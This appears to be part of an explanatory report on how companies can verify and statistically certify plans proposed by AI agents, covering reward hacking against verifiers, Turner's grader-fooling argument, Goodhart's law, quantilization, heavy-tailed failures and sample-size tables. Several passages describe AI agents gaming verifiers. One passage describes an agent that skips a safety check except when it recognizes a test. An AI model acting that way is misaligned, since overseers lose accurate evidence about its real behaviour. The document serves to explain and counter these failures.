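A better verifier reduces the problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training against GPT-4o-mini with training against a stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B. In training against GPT-4o-mini, its scores rose sharply while a reference panel's levelled off. With the stronger verifier, the verifier's and panel's scores moved closely together. A company can likewise compare its verifier's scores for a sample of winning plans with scores from a different kind of verifier or a person. If the gap widens as the search gets longer, the search is probably exploiting the company's verifier.

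### Turner's argument against searching for high grades

The alignment researcher Alex Turner makes a more general argument about the many proposals for safe AI that train an actor to suggest whichever plan a grader will rate highest. Suppose the grader rates plans by how many diamonds they seem likely to produce. Turner argues that the actor's goal is then a high rating, and a plan that fools the grader achieves this as well as one that makes diamonds. If the actor searches all possible plans, it is in effect looking for the one that fools the grader most. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader able to withstand an equally intelligent actor, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent.

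The argument doesn't apply to every use of scores. Turner doesn't object to someone thinking of a few plans and choosing the one that seems best, and expects little trouble when only a few actions are possible. An agent that writes 20 plans before seeing any scores is close to that situation, while one that rewrites a single plan for hundreds of rounds to raise its score is much closer to the case Turner warns about.

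Turner would prefer an agent that values diamonds themselves. Such an agent could predict that searching for ways to fool a grader would produce few diamonds, and so avoid that search. This requires a way to make an agent value diamonds. Turner suggests an approach but has not demonstrated that it works.

Another reply is that an agent uncertain about what people value would discount suspicious plans. In *Using expected utility for Good(hart)*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a world with about 1,000 features. People care about 100 of them, but the agent doesn't know which. The outcome is only as good as the worst feature that matters. Once 40 features are hard to improve, at least one of them almost certainly matters, so the agent does best by looking after all of them instead of sacrificing some to maximize the rest.

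Abram Demski argues in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* that a weighted mixture of slightly wrong measures is still a slightly wrong measure. An agent that optimizes it hard enough may accept a terrible result on the correct measure in return for gains on many others. Demski thinks learning from past forecasts can largely correct the regressional form of Goodhart's law, because a record of overestimates shows how much to subtract. It can't correct the errors in extreme scores that have rarely occurred before.

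The disagreement depends on which kinds of error the agent's model of the verifier includes, because uncertainty protects against those kinds. In the example of the verifier with the one-in-a-thousand flaw, an agent whose model included the flaw would treat a near-perfect score as a warning. An agent that allowed only for sampling noise would shrink the score a little and still choose the worthless plan.

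Demski also favors quantilization, which chooses at random from the top share of plans instead of always taking the highest scorer. Khattar and colleagues tried something similar, giving higher-scoring movements a higher chance of selection. With the two arm faults, this raised safe completion from about 48% to between 52% and 53%. The true benefit is probably smaller, because they picked the best of four settings for each fault using the same 600 episodes that produced these figures, and each gain was only about 1.5 standard errors if the episodes were independent.

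### Plans that run only once

A trading strategy that runs for a year produces about 250 daily returns. If the forecast was wrong, the returns will eventually show it, and the investor can stop. But a plan to move a company's customer records runs once and produces a single success or failure, so any further evidence has to come from somewhere else.

Simulated cases show how often the plan works across the situations that the simulator can generate. With 10,000 simulated cases, the standard error falls to about half a percentage point, but that precision applies only to the success rate in simulation. If the real database contains a type of record that the simulated ones lack, the plan could succeed in 99% of simulated cases and still fail on the real database.

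Repeated runs of the plan on one copy of the database show how much the agent's randomness affects the result. They can reveal that a plan fails one time in five for no visible reason, but not how it would perform on different data.

Comparing past forecasts with outcomes can show whether the forecasts are reliable. Suppose a company's agents have carried out 100 one-off plans, each with a forecast of about 80%, and only 62 succeeded. Similar forecasts should then be lowered to about 62%, with a standard error of about 5 points. Because this comparison uses real outcomes, it captures the combined effect of selection inflation, verifier error and an unrealistic simulator. The company would need about 110 completed plans to have an 80% chance of detecting that forecasts of 80% are ten points too high.

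A correction based on the results of past plans is an average for that class of plan, so it can't distinguish a sound plan from a poor one with the same forecast. It also applies only if the new plan resembles the past ones and came from a similar search. A record of plans each chosen from five candidates would understate how much choosing from 500 inflates the forecast. Companies usually learn the outcomes only of plans they carried out, so the record provides little evidence about the kinds of plan they rejected.

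### When failures differ in cost

A success rate weights every failure equally, which is a serious flaw when a few failures cause most of the loss. Suppose a plan saves $10,000 when it works, but one run in a thousand destroys records worth $50 million. The plan succeeds 99.9% of the time but loses about $40,000 per run on average.

Rehearsals are unlikely to reveal this. The chance that 200 rehearsals will include no such disaster is 82%, and even 200 rehearsals without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. The plan is worthwhile only if disasters occur in fewer than about one run in 5,000, and showing that would take roughly 15,000 rehearsals without a disaster.

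Selection weakens the evidence further. If 20 plans each have a 1% chance of disaster per rehearsal, any given plan has a 13% chance of completing 200 rehearsals without a disaster. But there is a 94% chance that at least one of the 20 will have a clean record, and a company looking for a safe plan would choose one that does.

When losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest can exceed all the others combined, the average loss in a sample is usually below the true average because most samples miss the largest losses. The company then has to limit the damage a failure can do, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach. This makes the plan safer even if nobody can estimate the probability of failure.

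### Changed conditions and recognized tests

A plan's true score depends on the tasks it faces. In the earlier customer-service example, plans B and C had nearly equal overall success rates, but plan C's depended on its strong results for deliveries and repairs. If refunds and billing later make up 80% of requests, plan C's expected success rate falls from 69% to 60.5%, while plan B's stays at 67.5%. The company can calculate this in advance if it knows how the mix will change, but not for a type of request that doesn't exist yet.

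Deploying a plan can change the conditions it was tested under. A large trading strategy moves the prices it trades at, and customers may learn which complaints lead to an automatic refund. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a recommendation system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes. In such a system, pursuing the measure can harm the goal, and a test on a fixed dataset can't detect this because the data don't respond to the system. Launching gradually and comparing real outcomes with the forecast gives better evidence, if early failures are tolerable.

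An agent may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose an agent normally skips a slow safety check in half of its runs, but always performs it when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 90% of tests, it will skip the check in 5% of test runs and 50% of real runs. Running more tests will only make the 5% estimate more precise. Choosing the candidate with the best test record may widen the gap, because it favors agents that are good at recognizing tests.

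If a model recognizes a test and behaves differently because of it, that is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues thought in 2022 that their models weren't capable of this, and warned that their formulas might fail for models that were. Evaluators can make tests harder to recognize by replaying real requests, and can check a random sample of real runs in the same way as test runs.

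### What certification costs

Even when every assumption holds, strict corrections reject many good plans. Suppose a company wants an 80% chance of detecting a plan that raises the success rate from p₀ = 60% to p₁ = 70%. If it knows the baseline rate exactly, the number of cases it needs is

n = [ (z_α√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀) ]².

For a one-sided 5% test of a single plan, z_α is 1.64. A Bonferroni correction for 20 plans lowers the significance level to 0.25% and raises z_α to 2.81. In both cases z_β is 0.84, which sets the power at 80%.

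| Plans tested | Cases per plan to detect 70% | Total runs | Cases per plan to detect 65% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 142 | 142 | 583 |
| 20 | 310 | 6,200 | 1,262 |
| 1,000 | 525 | 525,000 | 2,130 |

Correcting for 20 plans roughly doubles the number of cases each plan needs, so testing all 20 takes more than 40 times as many runs as testing one. If the baseline rate must also be estimated from an equal number of separate cases, testing a single plan takes about 280 cases for the plan and 280 for the baseline.

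A design that runs all 20 plans on 50 cases, then tests only the top scorer on 142 new ones, needs fewer runs, 1,142 in total. But if one plan has a true rate of 70% and the others 60%, the better plan scores highest in the first stage only about 36% of the time, so the overall chance of certifying it is about 29%.

With 50 cases and no second stage, certification is even less likely. A plan with a true rate of 70% has a 33% chance of passing the test if the company chose it in advance. If it is one of 20 and has to reach the corrected mark of 40 successes, its chance is 8%.

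Failing a test this weak is very little evidence against the plan. Suppose a plan is equally likely to have a true rate of 60% or 70%. After it fails the corrected test on 50 cases, the probability that its true rate is 70% falls only from 50% to 48%. After a failure on 310 cases, it would be about 17%. A failure therefore means the plan is probably no better only if the test used enough cases; otherwise there is too little data to tell.

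The same reasoning applies to the trading strategies that failed short held-out tests. As Gencay puts it, "non-certification is not non-existence".

To show that a plan offers no worthwhile improvement, a company needs a confidence interval that excludes any improvement large enough to matter. If a frozen plan succeeds in 60% of 310 fresh cases, the 95% interval runs from about 54.5% to 65.5%, which rules out a true rate of 70%. If a plan has merely failed the corrected test on 50 cases and the company still thinks it is promising, the company can freeze the plan and test it on 142 fresh cases. If it retests only one plan, the new test needs no correction for the other 19.
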